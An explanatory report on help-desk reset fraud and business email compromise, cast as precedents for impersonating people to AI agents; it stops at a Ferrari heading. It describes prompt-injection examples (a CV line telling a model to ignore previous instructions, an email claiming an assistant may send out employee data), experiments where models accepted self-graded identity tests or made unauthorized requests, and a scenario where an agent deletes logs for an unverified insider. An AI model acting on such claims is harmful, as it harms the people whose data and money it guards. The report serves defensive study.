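# Help-desk impersonation and business email fraud as precedents for the impersonation of people to AI agents

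## What help-desk calls, fraudulent emails and messages to AI agents have in common

Impersonation fraud means obtaining money, information or access by posing as someone entitled to it. Organizations have dealt with two versions for decades. In one, a caller poses as an employee and persuades the company's help desk to reset an account. In the other, an email that seems to come from an executive or a supplier leads finance staff to send money to the wrong bank account. In both, the fraudster deceives a person who has access the fraudster lacks. Companies have since connected AI systems to their inboxes and account-recovery desks, so the same false claims now reach software that can act on them.

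### Terms

Pretexting means inventing a role and a situation to get someone to act or disclose something. A man who phones an office posing as the photocopier engineer and asks who signs off the invoices is pretexting. According to Verizon, the fake story may be used to get personal information or money, or to get the victim to download malware.

Phishing is sending messages that pose as a trusted source, usually to obtain a login. Vishing, short for voice phishing, is pretexting or phishing by voice call. A familiar example is a caller who claims to be from the customer's bank's fraud team and asks the customer to read out the code that has just arrived by text. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that voice phishing was how attackers got in for 11% of the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, second only to the exploitation of software flaws, at 32%. Email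 phishing had dropped to 6%.

A help desk is the staff or system that restores access for people locked out of their accounts, such as an employee who has forgotten a password. A company may run its own help desk, outsource it or give the job to an AI assistant. Help desks also deal with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app. Attackers call help desks partly because a stolen password alone does not open an account with MFA, and a help desk can replace the second proof.

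In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal uses an email that seems to come from an executive, colleague or supplier to get someone to send money or disclose information. A typical example is a supplier's invoice that looks like last month's except for the account number. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) put exposed losses over a decade at more than $55 billion. It includes cases where the criminal has broken into a genuine mailbox and writes from there, so the sender's address may be correct.

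An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as an assistant that reads a meeting request, checks the calendar and sends a reply. Such systems make decisions and take action with limited human supervision, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

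Social engineering is the umbrella term for these deceptions. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity defines it as deceiving "an individual", which excludes software victims. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) proposes the term "synthetic social engineering" for deception aimed at an AI recipient, whether a person, a script or another agent sends it. This definition doesn't depend on whether an agent feels trust or duty as a person does, only on whether cues such as a claimed rank change its behavior.

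### Four steps

HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024) describes a campaign against American health organizations that contains the whole pattern. HC3 was the US health department's cybersecurity center.

1. The impersonator picks an identity with the right authority. The callers claimed to be employees in financial roles, whose accounts lead to payments.
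2. The impersonator supplies plausible details. The callers used a local area code and gave the last four digits of the employee's social security number, the corporate ID number and other personal facts. HC3 thought it likely that these came from networking sites, earlier data breaches and other public sources.
3. The impersonator gives a reason why the normal route is closed. The callers' phone was broken, so they could neither log in nor receive codes.
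4. The impersonator asks someone with more access to act. The help desk enrolled a new device for MFA, and the callers were in.

The attackers then committed payment fraud. They looked for logins to the websites of payers, the bodies that reimburse hospitals, and submitted forms there to change bank details. They used employees' email accounts to tell payment processors to divert legitimate payments to US accounts they controlled, then moved the money overseas. They also registered a domain that differed by one letter from the victim's and set up an account in the name of the victim's chief financial officer. Help-desk fraud and BEC can therefore be two stages of one crime, though either also occurs alone. According to published accounts, the 2023 intrusions at the casino company MGM Resorts and the household-products maker Clorox began with similar calls.

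The third step, which deserves the most attention, is to explain why the ordinary login won't work. An impersonator who could pass that login wouldn't need the help desk. Honest customers give the same explanation, because people do break their phones, and a help desk that turned them all away would serve no purpose. Impersonators can also use excuses to avoid later checks. HC3 warns that when staff offer to call back on the number in the employee's file, the caller may claim to be too busy to take the call.

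Fraudulent emails follow the same order. The sender uses the name of a chief executive or regular supplier for authority and a real invoice number for detail. The sender then says that the executive is about to board a plane and cannot talk, or that the supplier's old bank account has closed, and asks a clerk with access to the payment system to help. The recipient does not have to be human for this sequence to be used. In one test in *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis wrote to an email agent, posing as a colleague who was working from home, could not get into the customer database and needed the week's customer export.

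### The insider performs the harmful act

In each case, the impersonator can deceive a person or agent who has the necessary permission instead of defeating the system that guards the account or the money. A help-desk worker is allowed to enroll a phone, and a clerk is allowed to pay an invoice. Each does so in the normal way but on behalf of the wrong person, so the log shows an authorized employee carrying out a routine task.

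An old computer security term for this arrangement is "confused deputy", meaning a party with high privileges who misuses them on behalf of a party with fewer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, applies the term to AI agents. In one of its invented scenarios, an agent that installs software patches can write to any file on the company's machines. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to and nothing checks whether the person asking belongs to the privileged IT group. In another scenario, involving a procurement agent, detection is delayed because the actions run under a trusted agent's identity, which makes the audit logs look legitimate.

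The scenarios illustrate the problem but are not evidence of how often such incidents happen. Permissions attached to an employee or agent determine what that worker may do, but not whether the person making a request is allowed to have it done.

### Claim, proof and authorization

That second question has three parts, and both victims and software designers tend to run them together. NIST's definitions keep them apart.

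A claimed identity is a declaration of personal attributes that nobody has yet validated or verified. "This is Maria from accounts" is a claimed identity, and so is a signature at the end of an email.

Proof, or authentication, is the process by which a claimant shows possession and control of an authenticator bound to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. Reciting an employee number does not meet this definition, and NIST lists the checking of personal facts separately, as knowledge-based verification. The hospital case shows the weakness of such checks, because the callers knew the facts. At enrollment, the help desk bound the new device to the account, which gave the impersonators a genuine authenticator that could satisfy the MFA check at later logins.

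Authorization is the decision to grant access. It can fail even when identity is certain, such as when a real employee who is correctly logged in asks for a colleague's salary file.

Language models can confuse claims with proof in their own way. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the bare claim. They then asked each model to devise questions to test it. Claude declined to run an identity test. ChatGPT asked questions but held that good answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the user had supplied no credential. When asked what the new status allowed, Qwen and Mistral both answered that it brought no additional access. This is only modestly reassuring, because it rests on the models'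 own statements in a chat without tools. If an application stored the verdict and other software relied on it, the mistake could have wider effects.

Boots' experiments show the opposite failure, in which proof is sound but authorization is missing. An agent had agreed to help prepare a briefing, but its user had not approved any release. A second agent, whose identity the test system had authenticated, then proposed an external release. The first agent made an unauthorized request in 26 of 60 runs when the message did not mention the earlier agreement, and in 58 of 60 when the message cited the agreement as a reason to proceed. It judged the evidence for the briefing correctly throughout. In a separate comparison, the rate of unauthorized requests under attack rose from 47.5% to 76.25% when the agent was shown where the reports came from. Instructions to check evidence and permissions, together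 with validated evidence records, brought the rate down to 15%. Boots used a single small model, Qwen3-4B, on fictional tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents companies now deploy, but the distinction between knowing who is asking and knowing what they may ask for does not depend on them.

Proof of identity also has to come from somewhere the impersonator does not control. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents very confidently identified an email as social engineering and refused it. Because they could validate identities only on the same platforms an attacker might have compromised, and never seriously considered that the message could be genuine, their correct refusal was closer to a good guess than to verification.

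### Impersonation and prompt injection

Readers familiar with AI security will probably think of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model reads so that the model does something its user did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them. Databases had a similar problem, which programmers fixed with queries that keep commands and data apart. David C doubts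 that a fix of this kind will ever exist for language models and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies.

An impersonator's email need not hide anything, because it is an ordinary request that arrives in the usual place under a false name. A useful test is whether the request would be proper if the sender really were the person named. If someone posing as the head of a team asks for a file that the real head is entitled to see, the request passes and only the identity is false. The line in the CV fails, since no candidate has the authority to instruct the recruiter's software, whatever name is at the top of the page. Varonis concludes that defenses against prompt injection concentrate on what the model takes in from data, whereas defenses against "agent phishing" have to establish who is asking before anything sensitive happens.

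Prompt injection and social engineering overlap, as Varonis concedes, because even "can you send me the credentials?" contains an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* goes further and classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model. Many real attacks are both. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email about a company restructuring that refers to last week's meeting, lists some believable chores and says the reader's AI assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The email combines prompt injection, in its instruction to the assistant, with the familiar tone and invented authorization of pretexting. In testing, it worked half the time with one particular user request.

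The overlap matters for defense because filters that look for malicious text do badly against a well-written lie, such as a request in a colleague's name that contains no suspicious words. OpenAI observes that spotting such a message amounts to detecting misinformation, often without the context that would expose it.

### Checks enforced in software and checks left to judgment

If neither people nor models can reliably recognize the lie, much depends on what happens after they believe it. A company's policy may require help-desk staff to confirm a caller's identity before resetting a password, while the reset button works whether they do so or not. This check is left to judgment, so it holds only if the employee decides to apply it and applies it well. The company could instead enforce a check in software by keeping the button inactive until the account holder approves the reset on a device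 already registered to the account. Even an employee who fully believed the caller could not then reset the password without that approval.

The same distinction applies to agents. An instruction such as "verify the sender's identity before acting" leaves the check to the agent's judgment, and the agent that Varonis tested gave away credentials despite having one. A reset tool enforces the check if it rejects every command that lacks a fresh approval from the company's login system and the agent cannot produce that approval itself. OpenAI compares agents to customer-service staff, whose refunds are capped by a separate system because employers expect customers to mislead staff sometimes.

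Some checks only appear to be enforced. A form that cannot be submitted until someone ticks "identity verified" ensures only that the box is ticked. An employee may tick it after hearing a convincing story, or an agent may fill in the field after quizzing the person and grading the answers itself. In both cases, the software simply records a judgment. A check can also become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against systems that decide an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on that decision afterwards.

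Enforcement is also limited by what software can determine. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers the moment after an agent has proposed an action and before the action takes effect. Software can then determine whether the action stays within a budget or uses only permitted tools, but it can only estimate whether the action is what the user intended. The paper objects to using the word "verified" for both. By the same reasoning, code can establish that a registered phone approved a reset but not that a caller's phone is broken. An honest employee with a broken phone fails the enforced check, as an impostor does, and someone then has to decide whether to make an exception.

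David C relays the design rule that a model handling a party's information should have no more privileges than that party. The rule is sound for an agent that sorts mail from strangers, but a help desk cannot follow it strictly because its job is to do things for locked-out people that they cannot do themselves.

Companies designed their defenses against impersonation (callbacks, second approvals, payment limits, staff training) for human employees, and most combine enforced conditions with someone's judgment. Which defenses still stop an impersonator when an AI agent takes the employee's place, and which worked only because a person could become suspicious?

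## How a caller gets a help desk to reset an account

The calls to American health organizations are examples of the reset attack, in which an impersonator takes over an account through the service that restores lost access. Investigators attribute many of the best-known cases to Scattered Spider, their name for a loose group of hackers.

### The steps of the attack

The attack starts with research on one employee. MDSec, a security consultancy, concluded that Scattered Spider's main way in was a stolen identity rather than a flaw in the network. The group's members called in-house or outsourced help desks and gave highly specific details they had collected beforehand.

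The employee a caller impersonates determines how much access a successful call provides. A salesperson's account may give access to a mailbox and some customer files, while an administrator's account can often be used to change other people's accounts. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, summarized a September 2025 US criminal complaint that centers on attacks on seven companies. Nearly all of the attacks allegedly began when a help desk reset a password for the hackers, who then took over an administrator's account and used it to steal data.

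Vectra AI's *The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook*, a security vendor's reading of an FBI affidavit, describes an intrusion at an unnamed luxury retailer in May 2025. The attackers allegedly called the IT help desk from two Google Voice numbers, posed as employees, and asked it to reset the employees' credentials, including the passwords and the phones used for MFA. Google Voice is an internet phone service, so a call from one of its numbers doesn't show that the caller has the employee's phone.

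A caller who is refused can try again, and at a large help desk will probably reach a different worker. As an illustration, if each call independently had a 10% chance of success, a caller who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Some companies have hired callers to measure the real success rate.

If the worker agrees, the desk issues a new password and registers a new device for MFA, and the caller's next login passes every automatic check. An impersonator who has neither the password nor the employee's device needs both changes, because a new password is useless while the codes still go to the employee's phone. Someone who has already bought or stolen the password needs only the new device.

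One reset can give an intruder access to email, shared files and customer records, because many companies put their applications behind one central login. Kutscher recommends this setup because it gives the company a single place to control access. Kutscher adds that intruders collect session cookies and long-lived access tokens, which keep a user or a connected program logged in. A stolen token may keep working after the company changes the password again, so undoing the reset does not necessarily remove the intruder.

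The last step is usually extortion. In the September 2025 complaint, the Justice Department accuses Thalha Jubair, a 19-year-old from London, of conspiring to enter US companies' networks through social engineering, steal and encrypt their data, and demand payment for its return. Prosecutors say victims paid at least $115 million. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that Jubair contacted the help desk of the US Courts' network on January 8, 2025 and tricked a worker into carrying out a reset.

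### Why the recovery route defeats a strong login

A strong login requires something an impersonator cannot easily get. A security key, for example, is a small device that works only with the genuine website, so it protects even an employee who has fallen for a fake login page. Companies that issue such keys have blocked a large class of attacks on the login itself.

Account recovery exists for people who can no longer prove their identity in the usual way. A help desk cannot ask a caller to confirm a request on a phone the caller says is broken, so it has to accept other evidence. Often this has been facts about the employee, which an outsider can look up or buy. An attacker can choose between the login and the help desk, so the account is only as secure as the weaker of the two. A security key adds little protection if the help desk will remove it for anyone who knows an employee number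 and a manager's name.

For the same reason, improving the login can leave overall risk higher than a company expects. Kutscher reports that email phishing declined as automated controls improved, and that attackers turned to live, voice-based deception instead. Stronger login may also add to the help desk's work, because employees can lose the phones or keys it requires them to carry.

The real employee's old password stops working after the reset, so the employee could alert the company. But people tend to suspect a technical fault and report it to the help desk, which may treat the report and the earlier call as separate routine problems. An automatic notice of every reset would make it easier to connect the two, if the notice goes somewhere the intruder cannot read it and the employee sees it in time.

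### MGM Resorts: a documented loss and an unconfirmed call

The most famous example is the attack on MGM Resorts in September 2023. The losses are well documented, but the way in is not.

In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that October, MGM Resorts (2023) said it had shut down systems to protect customer information, which disrupted some of its properties. It estimated that the incident reduced earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, amortization and rent by about $100 million. Occupancy was 88% in September, against 93% a year earlier. One-time costs such as consultants and lawyers came to less than $10 million, so most of the damage came from interrupted business. S&P Global (2023) put the $100 million at roughly 10% of the company's earnings, on a similar measure, in the third quarter of 2022.

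MGM also disclosed that the criminals had obtained personal details of some people who were customers before March 2019, including driver's license numbers and, for a limited number of them, Social Security and passport numbers. MGM did not explain in the filing how they got in, or mention a phone call or a help desk.

The story of the MGM help desk call comes from a social media post by vx-underground, a group that collects and publishes malware samples. According to the post, the ransomware gang ALPHV found an employee on LinkedIn, called the help desk and compromised the company with a "10-minute conversation". News outlets and security vendors have repeated the phrase ever since, but MGM has never confirmed the story.

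The post warrants caution because it included no recording, log or named witness, and vx-underground had no part in MGM's investigation. Within days ALPHV published a statement denying that it had previously claimed the attack to anyone, publicly or privately, so it is unclear where vx-underground got the story. A help-desk call remains plausible because the same method appears in later criminal charges, but the ten-minute figure should not be treated as a measurement. The post also leaves out what the worker asked the caller, so we cannot tell from MGM's case whether the desk skipped its checks or the impersonator passed them.

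### Clorox v. Cognizant: an allegation that nobody checked

The lawsuit over the August 2023 attack on Clorox contains much more detail about the calls, though most of it comes from one side. Clorox had hired the IT services company Cognizant in 2013 to run its employee service desk, whose work included password recovery and credential resets. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant for $380 million plus punitive damages in the Superior Court of California in Alameda County.

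Clorox maintains that it had given Cognizant a clear procedure. *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that desk workers had to verify callers through MyID, an internal Clorox system, and notify the relevant personnel after any reset. The notice gave someone a chance to catch a false request that had passed verification.

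Clorox's complaint includes partial transcripts of three calls. According to the Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the transcripts allegedly show support staff resetting passwords without asking for even an employee number or a manager's name. In one call, the hacker says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the worker offers to provide one. The complaint contends that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy", according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025).

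Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that others were responsible for protecting Clorox's network. The dispute is partly about the contract, but there is also a real gap in outsourced support. The company that owns the accounts decides what a reset can unlock, while the contractor's staff decide who gets one, so each can regard the other as responsible for security.

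TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists Clorox's claims as breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. In the latest ruling reported in the press, from March 2026, a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim and allowed most of the suit to continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The account of the calls therefore remains an allegation, supported by excerpts that Clorox selected.

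If the transcripts are accurate, the software also let the worker issue a password without anyone having verified the caller. Clorox's procedure therefore depended on the worker's judgment, even though the contract required it. A reset tool that stayed locked until MyID confirmed the caller's identity would have stopped that call, even with the same careless worker. Whether it would have stopped a better-prepared caller depends on what MyID required.

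### Co-op and Marks & Spencer: impersonators who had the answers

The attacks on two British retailers in April 2025 suggest what a better-prepared caller can do. Executives of both companies described the attacks to members of Parliament that July (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

Co-op, which runs food stores and funeral homes, gave the fuller account of how the attackers got in. A committee member asked whether it had been a victim of social engineering, which the member described as phoning the IT staff, pretending to be another person and asking for a password change. "Absolutely," replied Rob Elsey, the group's chief digital information officer. Elsey said the attackers had impersonated a colleague and successfully answered several security questions to get the account reset. This is unusually direct confirmation from a victim, although he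 did not say which desk performed the reset or what the questions were.

The impersonators began to misuse the account on a Friday, about an hour after the reset. Co-op's systems raised an alert within minutes, and its security team spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts and restricting what the intruders could do. By Sunday the company had cut off remote access. The following Thursday, it found software inside its network trying to contact a website that the attackers controlled, and it blocked the traffic. Attackers typically make this kind of connection before they install ransomware.

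Co-op avoided the ransomware and paid no ransom, but the attackers copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, and the company had to rebuild about 40 key systems. It restored service after roughly two weeks. Its online business and payment systems kept running because they were on separate parts of the network. This separation is a good example of a check enforced in software, since it worked regardless of what anyone believed during the call. It limited the damage but did not prevent the reset.

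Marks & Spencer lost far more, and less is known about how its attackers got in. Archie Norman, the chairman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the April 17 break-in involved "sophisticated impersonation" and a third party. He said the attackers had posed as a particular person, using that person's details, rather than simply asking for a new password. The company noticed them two days later. It estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Norman said that 50,000 people, including contractors, work on the company's systems, and that an attacker needs to succeed with only one of them.

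Norman did not mention a help desk. An article from King's College London gives the common account, in which a contractor's support desk apparently reset an administrator's password, but neither M&S nor the contractor has confirmed it. Suspicion fell on Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which ran the M&S service desk at the time. TCS denies a connection, and Retail Systems' *M&S ends TCS helpdesk contract following spring cyber attack* reports that the company told Parliament it had found no sign of a compromise in its own network. M&S later moved the service desk to other suppliers, but according to a TCS statement in The Grocer, the tender had begun in January 2025 and M&S had made its choice well before the attack. The end of the contract is therefore weak evidence about the break-in.

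Co-op and Clorox are the more useful pair for anyone designing a defense. At Clorox, the worker allegedly did not ask the questions. If so, stricter enforcement would have helped. At Co-op, someone asked them and the impersonator knew the answers, so the company needed a kind of proof that an outsider could not supply.

### How many breaches begin this way

No public dataset counts help-desk resets separately, so any estimate of their share has to rely on broader categories. The highest figure is Mandiant's 11% for voice phishing in the intrusions it investigated in 2025. Organizations call in Mandiant as a specialist after an attack, so its cases may lean toward serious intrusions at large companies.

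Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers October 2024 to November 2025 and draws on almost a hundred contributors, including insurers, police forces and investigators. Of the some 20,000 breaches in its dataset, 6% (on the order of 1,200) began with pretexting, 16% with phishing and 31% with the exploitation of software flaws.

The two percentages measure different things. Mandiant's category includes any deception by voice, while Verizon classifies attacks by method. Verizon uses "phishing" only for a message that the victim receives and acts on later, and "pretexting" only for a live exchange in which the attacker can respond to what the victim says. Most of these live exchanges happen by voice, but some take place by text message or in an email thread.

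Both categories also include calls to employees from attackers posing as IT support, so calls to help desks must make up less than the full 11% of Mandiant's cases. *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) describes attacks of this kind. The deception resembles a reset attack, but the victims give away their own access, so no help-desk rule about resets would stop it.

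It is also uncertain whether the method is spreading. Mandiant saw a sharp rise in voice phishing. Verizon found no statistically significant change in pretexting's share of breaches from the year before, but began to list it separately because several prominent ransomware attacks had started that way. Partly as a result, the share of breaches that began with stolen or misused credentials dropped from 22% to 13%; it would have been 16% if Verizon had not split off pretexting. A call that ends with a new password can reasonably go under either heading, so year-to-year changes of a few points deserve little weight. The figures do suggest that the method is a common way in, though well behind software flaws, and that it features in some of the most expensive attacks.

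### The help desk's conflict of duties

Companies set up help desks to get people back to work, and they judge them largely by how quickly they do it. *Clorox sues Cognizant over 2023 cyberattack*, from the security site BeyondMachines, describes support staff as under pressure to keep the customer happy and close tickets (records of individual requests) fast. *The help desk is becoming the new intrusion broker* (Wes, 2026) says that slowing down every request harms the business, but that a desk that aims only at closing tickets may give a convincing caller lasting access.

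The usual performance figures can hide the danger, because the desk records an impersonator's four-minute reset as a quick and successful call. If a worker turns away an honest employee who has to give a presentation in ten minutes, the desk records an unresolved ticket and perhaps a complaint. The worker faces the consequences of caution immediately, while the harm from a wrong reset appears later and falls on someone else, or on a different company if the desk is outsourced. Clorox's lawsuit is an attempt to make the contractor pay for that harm.

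Help desk workers find it harder to stay cautious because impersonators are rare. If one reset request in 10,000 were false, and a stricter check caught every false one but also turned away 2% of honest callers, the desk would refuse about 200 employees for each impersonator it stopped. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general because almost everyone who reports a broken phone is telling the truth, and workers learn this from experience.

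Verizon notes that employees can learn a few simple tests for a suspicious email, such as whether it comes from outside the company. It is much harder to train help-desk workers to refuse a caller who is manipulating them, because their job is to help and the caller can adapt to any sign of doubt.

Wes proposes asking for independent evidence only when a request would change something important. The help desk could then answer a question about a printer quickly but require a stronger identity check before registering a new MFA device. Fewer honest people would face a delay, but the delay would fall mainly on employees who are completely locked out and have the least evidence to offer. Replacing the desk's staff with an AI assistant does not remove this conflict, because the company still wants fast recovery and has to decide what the assistant may accept as proof. The 2026 Instagram breach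 went through such an assistant.

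## How fraudulent emails get payments sent

In business email compromise, a criminal can get a company's money without taking over an account, by getting an employee who can make payments to send it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its definition of the fraud covers phone numbers and virtual meeting software as well as email, so it includes a fraud that begins with an email and continues on a video call.

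### The main forms

In the simplest form of this fraud, a criminal finds out who runs a company and who handles its payments, then emails someone in finance under the chief executive's name. The message mentions a confidential deal and asks for a transfer that day to an account the company has never paid. If the employee agrees, the criminal supplies the account details and may make further requests.

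The employee sees a familiar name and a plausible reason for the payment. The sender's address may be wrong, but some mail programs, particularly on phones, show only the name until the reader taps it. If the reason is an acquisition, the employee cannot tell whether it is real, because a clerk would not normally hear about one before the company announced it.

A criminal can also make a more ordinary request by posing as a company the victim already buys from. The criminal writes that the supplier's bank account has changed, or sends an invoice with a new account number. After an employee updates the supplier's record, payments for goods the company really did receive go to the criminal, and a single update can redirect many of them.

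In this case only the account number is false, and the employee can't tell from the number who controls the account. They can confirm that the order is genuine, the amount is right and the payment is due without detecting the fraud. It may go unnoticed until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, which can take weeks on ordinary credit terms.

In the form that is hardest to notice, the criminal gets into a real mailbox, perhaps with a stolen password, reads the correspondence and waits until a payment is due. The criminal then replies in the existing conversation with new bank details. The recipient sees the correct address, the earlier messages quoted underneath and details that only the two parties should know, but cannot see that someone else is typing. If the recipient writes back to ask whether the new account is genuine, the criminal will answer.

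House buyers are also vulnerable to this kind of fraud, because they expect to send a large sum to a firm they barely know. In March 2025, according to the FBI, an elderly buyer in Missouri received a compromised email from the "title company", the firm that handles the closing of an American property sale. It contained instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a scam victim, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

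In April, a city government in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the money.

Criminals also combine these forms. Fortra's *Hint*, an email security vendor's blog post retelling a Dark Reading report, describes intruders who broke into an Israeli startup's email server and followed its funding talks with a Chinese venture capital fund. They then registered a look-alike domain for each firm and stole $1 million from the fund. Criminals can keep using look-alike domains after the mailbox's owner changes the password.

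### What email authentication proves

Email's basic design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. Three standards limit this by checking the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
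- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature to the message. The receiving server checks it against a key that the signing domain has published.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) connects these results to the address the reader sees.

DMARC is necessary because an email can pass SPF or DKIM for a domain other than the one in its "From" line. A criminal could send mail that passes SPF for the criminal's own domain while the reader sees a bank's address. Under the current version of the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes DMARC only if SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the visible one. The match can be strict, meaning the two domains are identical, or relaxed, meaning both fall under the same organization's domain.

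A domain's owner also publishes a request about messages that fail. The owner can ask receivers to reject them, treat them as suspicious, or take no special action while the owner studies reports about them. Receivers may ignore the request, partly because some legitimate messages also fail.

When a company asks receivers to reject messages that fail the check and the receiver complies, a stranger can no longer put the company's exact address in the "From" line and reach the inbox. Software enforces this check, which protects an employee and an AI agent equally because the message reaches neither of them. But a pass means only that the domain's owner authorized the use of that domain. Herr and Levine expressly exclude visually similar domains and misuse of the display name, the human-readable name beside the address.

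| What the criminal does | What the reader sees | DMARC result |
|---|---|---|
| Forges the company's exact address | The correct address, if the message arrives | Fail |
| Registers a look-alike domain and sets it up properly | An address that is wrong by a letter or so | Pass, for the look-alike domain |
| Uses a webmail account under an executive's name | The correct name and an unrelated address | Pass, for the webmail provider |
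| Logs in to the real mailbox | The correct address and the real conversation | Pass, for the real domain |

Emails from look-alike domains pass DMARC because the criminal owns the domain and can publish the same records as any other owner, while emails from hijacked mailboxes pass because the company's own server sends them. DMARC is working as designed in both cases. It authenticates the domain, but doesn't verify who wrote the email or whether that person may change a supplier's bank details. An agent that receives "DMARC: pass" with an email therefore has evidence only that the domain was authenticated.

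### Google and Facebook: genuine debts and a false account

In the best-documented supplier fraud, a Lithuanian named Evaldas Rimasauskas obtained more than $120 million from two American internet companies between 2013 and 2015. *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, is based on an indictment to which he pleaded guilty, court filings, and statements in open court.

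Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer that did regular multimillion-dollar business with both victims. He opened bank accounts in that name in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees of the victims then received emails that seemed to come from the manufacturer, with instructions to pay the money owed to it into those accounts. The Register (2019) identifies the manufacturer as Quanta, of Taiwan, and reports that the scheme used look-alike domains and email accounts.

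Once the money arrived, Rimasauskas quickly moved it to accounts in several countries, including Slovakia, Hungary and Hong Kong. Banks might have questioned such large transfers, so he arranged for the banks to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters with false signatures of the victims' executives and false company stamps. He therefore deceived both the victims' finance staff and the banks, either of whom could have stopped him.

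Prosecutors did not name the victims, but Google and Facebook commented on the case. According to Claims Journal's *Fraudster Admits Scamming $100M from Facebook and Google* (2019), a person familiar with it put the amounts stolen at about $23 million from Google in 2013 and $98 million from Facebook in 2015. Google said it had detected the fraud and recovered its money, and Facebook said it had recovered most of its loss soon afterwards. The judge sentenced Rimasauskas to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution.

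The missing control was apparently independent confirmation of the new bank details, such as a callback to a contact at Quanta already on file. This is an inference, because the prosecutors' account does not describe the companies' procedures. Several other checks would probably have missed the fraud. A second approver who compared the payment with the order would have found a genuine debt. A bank that matched the payee's name to the account might also have found nothing wrong, because the Latvian company had the same name as the supplier.

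### Arup: a video call without a conversation

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to criminals after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. The case became famous as a deepfake fraud, which uses AI-generated imitations of real people. The technology sounds less impressive in the police account than in many retellings.

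According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, the employee first received an email supposedly from the chief financial officer at the British head office. Kong's *'Everyone looked real'* reports that the email mentioned a secret transaction. The criminals invited the employee to a group video meeting where everyone else was fake. Police believe the criminals had made the video in advance from public recordings of the people they impersonated. Nobody in the video interacted with the employee. The fake executive gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest by instant message.

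The employee had been suspicious of the first message. Dezeen, citing CNN, reports that the employee was reassured by seeing people on the call who looked and sounded like known colleagues. The employee thus treated the call as a check, but it provided no independent evidence, because the criminals had arranged it and supplied everyone else on it.

The employee then made 15 transfers, according to HKFP (2024), which works out to an average of about HK$13 million each. The Hong Kong Government says the money went to five local bank accounts. The employee could have stopped before each transfer. The fraud came to light when the employee raised the matter with headquarters.

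The missing control was a check with headquarters, before the first payment, through a channel the criminals had not supplied. A question during the meeting might also have exposed the fraud, because the recorded participants could not have answered it. Public accounts of the case do not describe Arup's payment rules, so it is unclear whether the company required a second person to approve such transfers or capped their total.

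Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the incident "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) and said that none of the company's systems had been compromised. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software, which took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing. But the method was used again in May 2024, when someone impersonating a chief financial officer told an employee of another multinational in Hong Kong, during a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes, to transfer almost HK$4 million.

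### Ferrari: a question the caller could not answer

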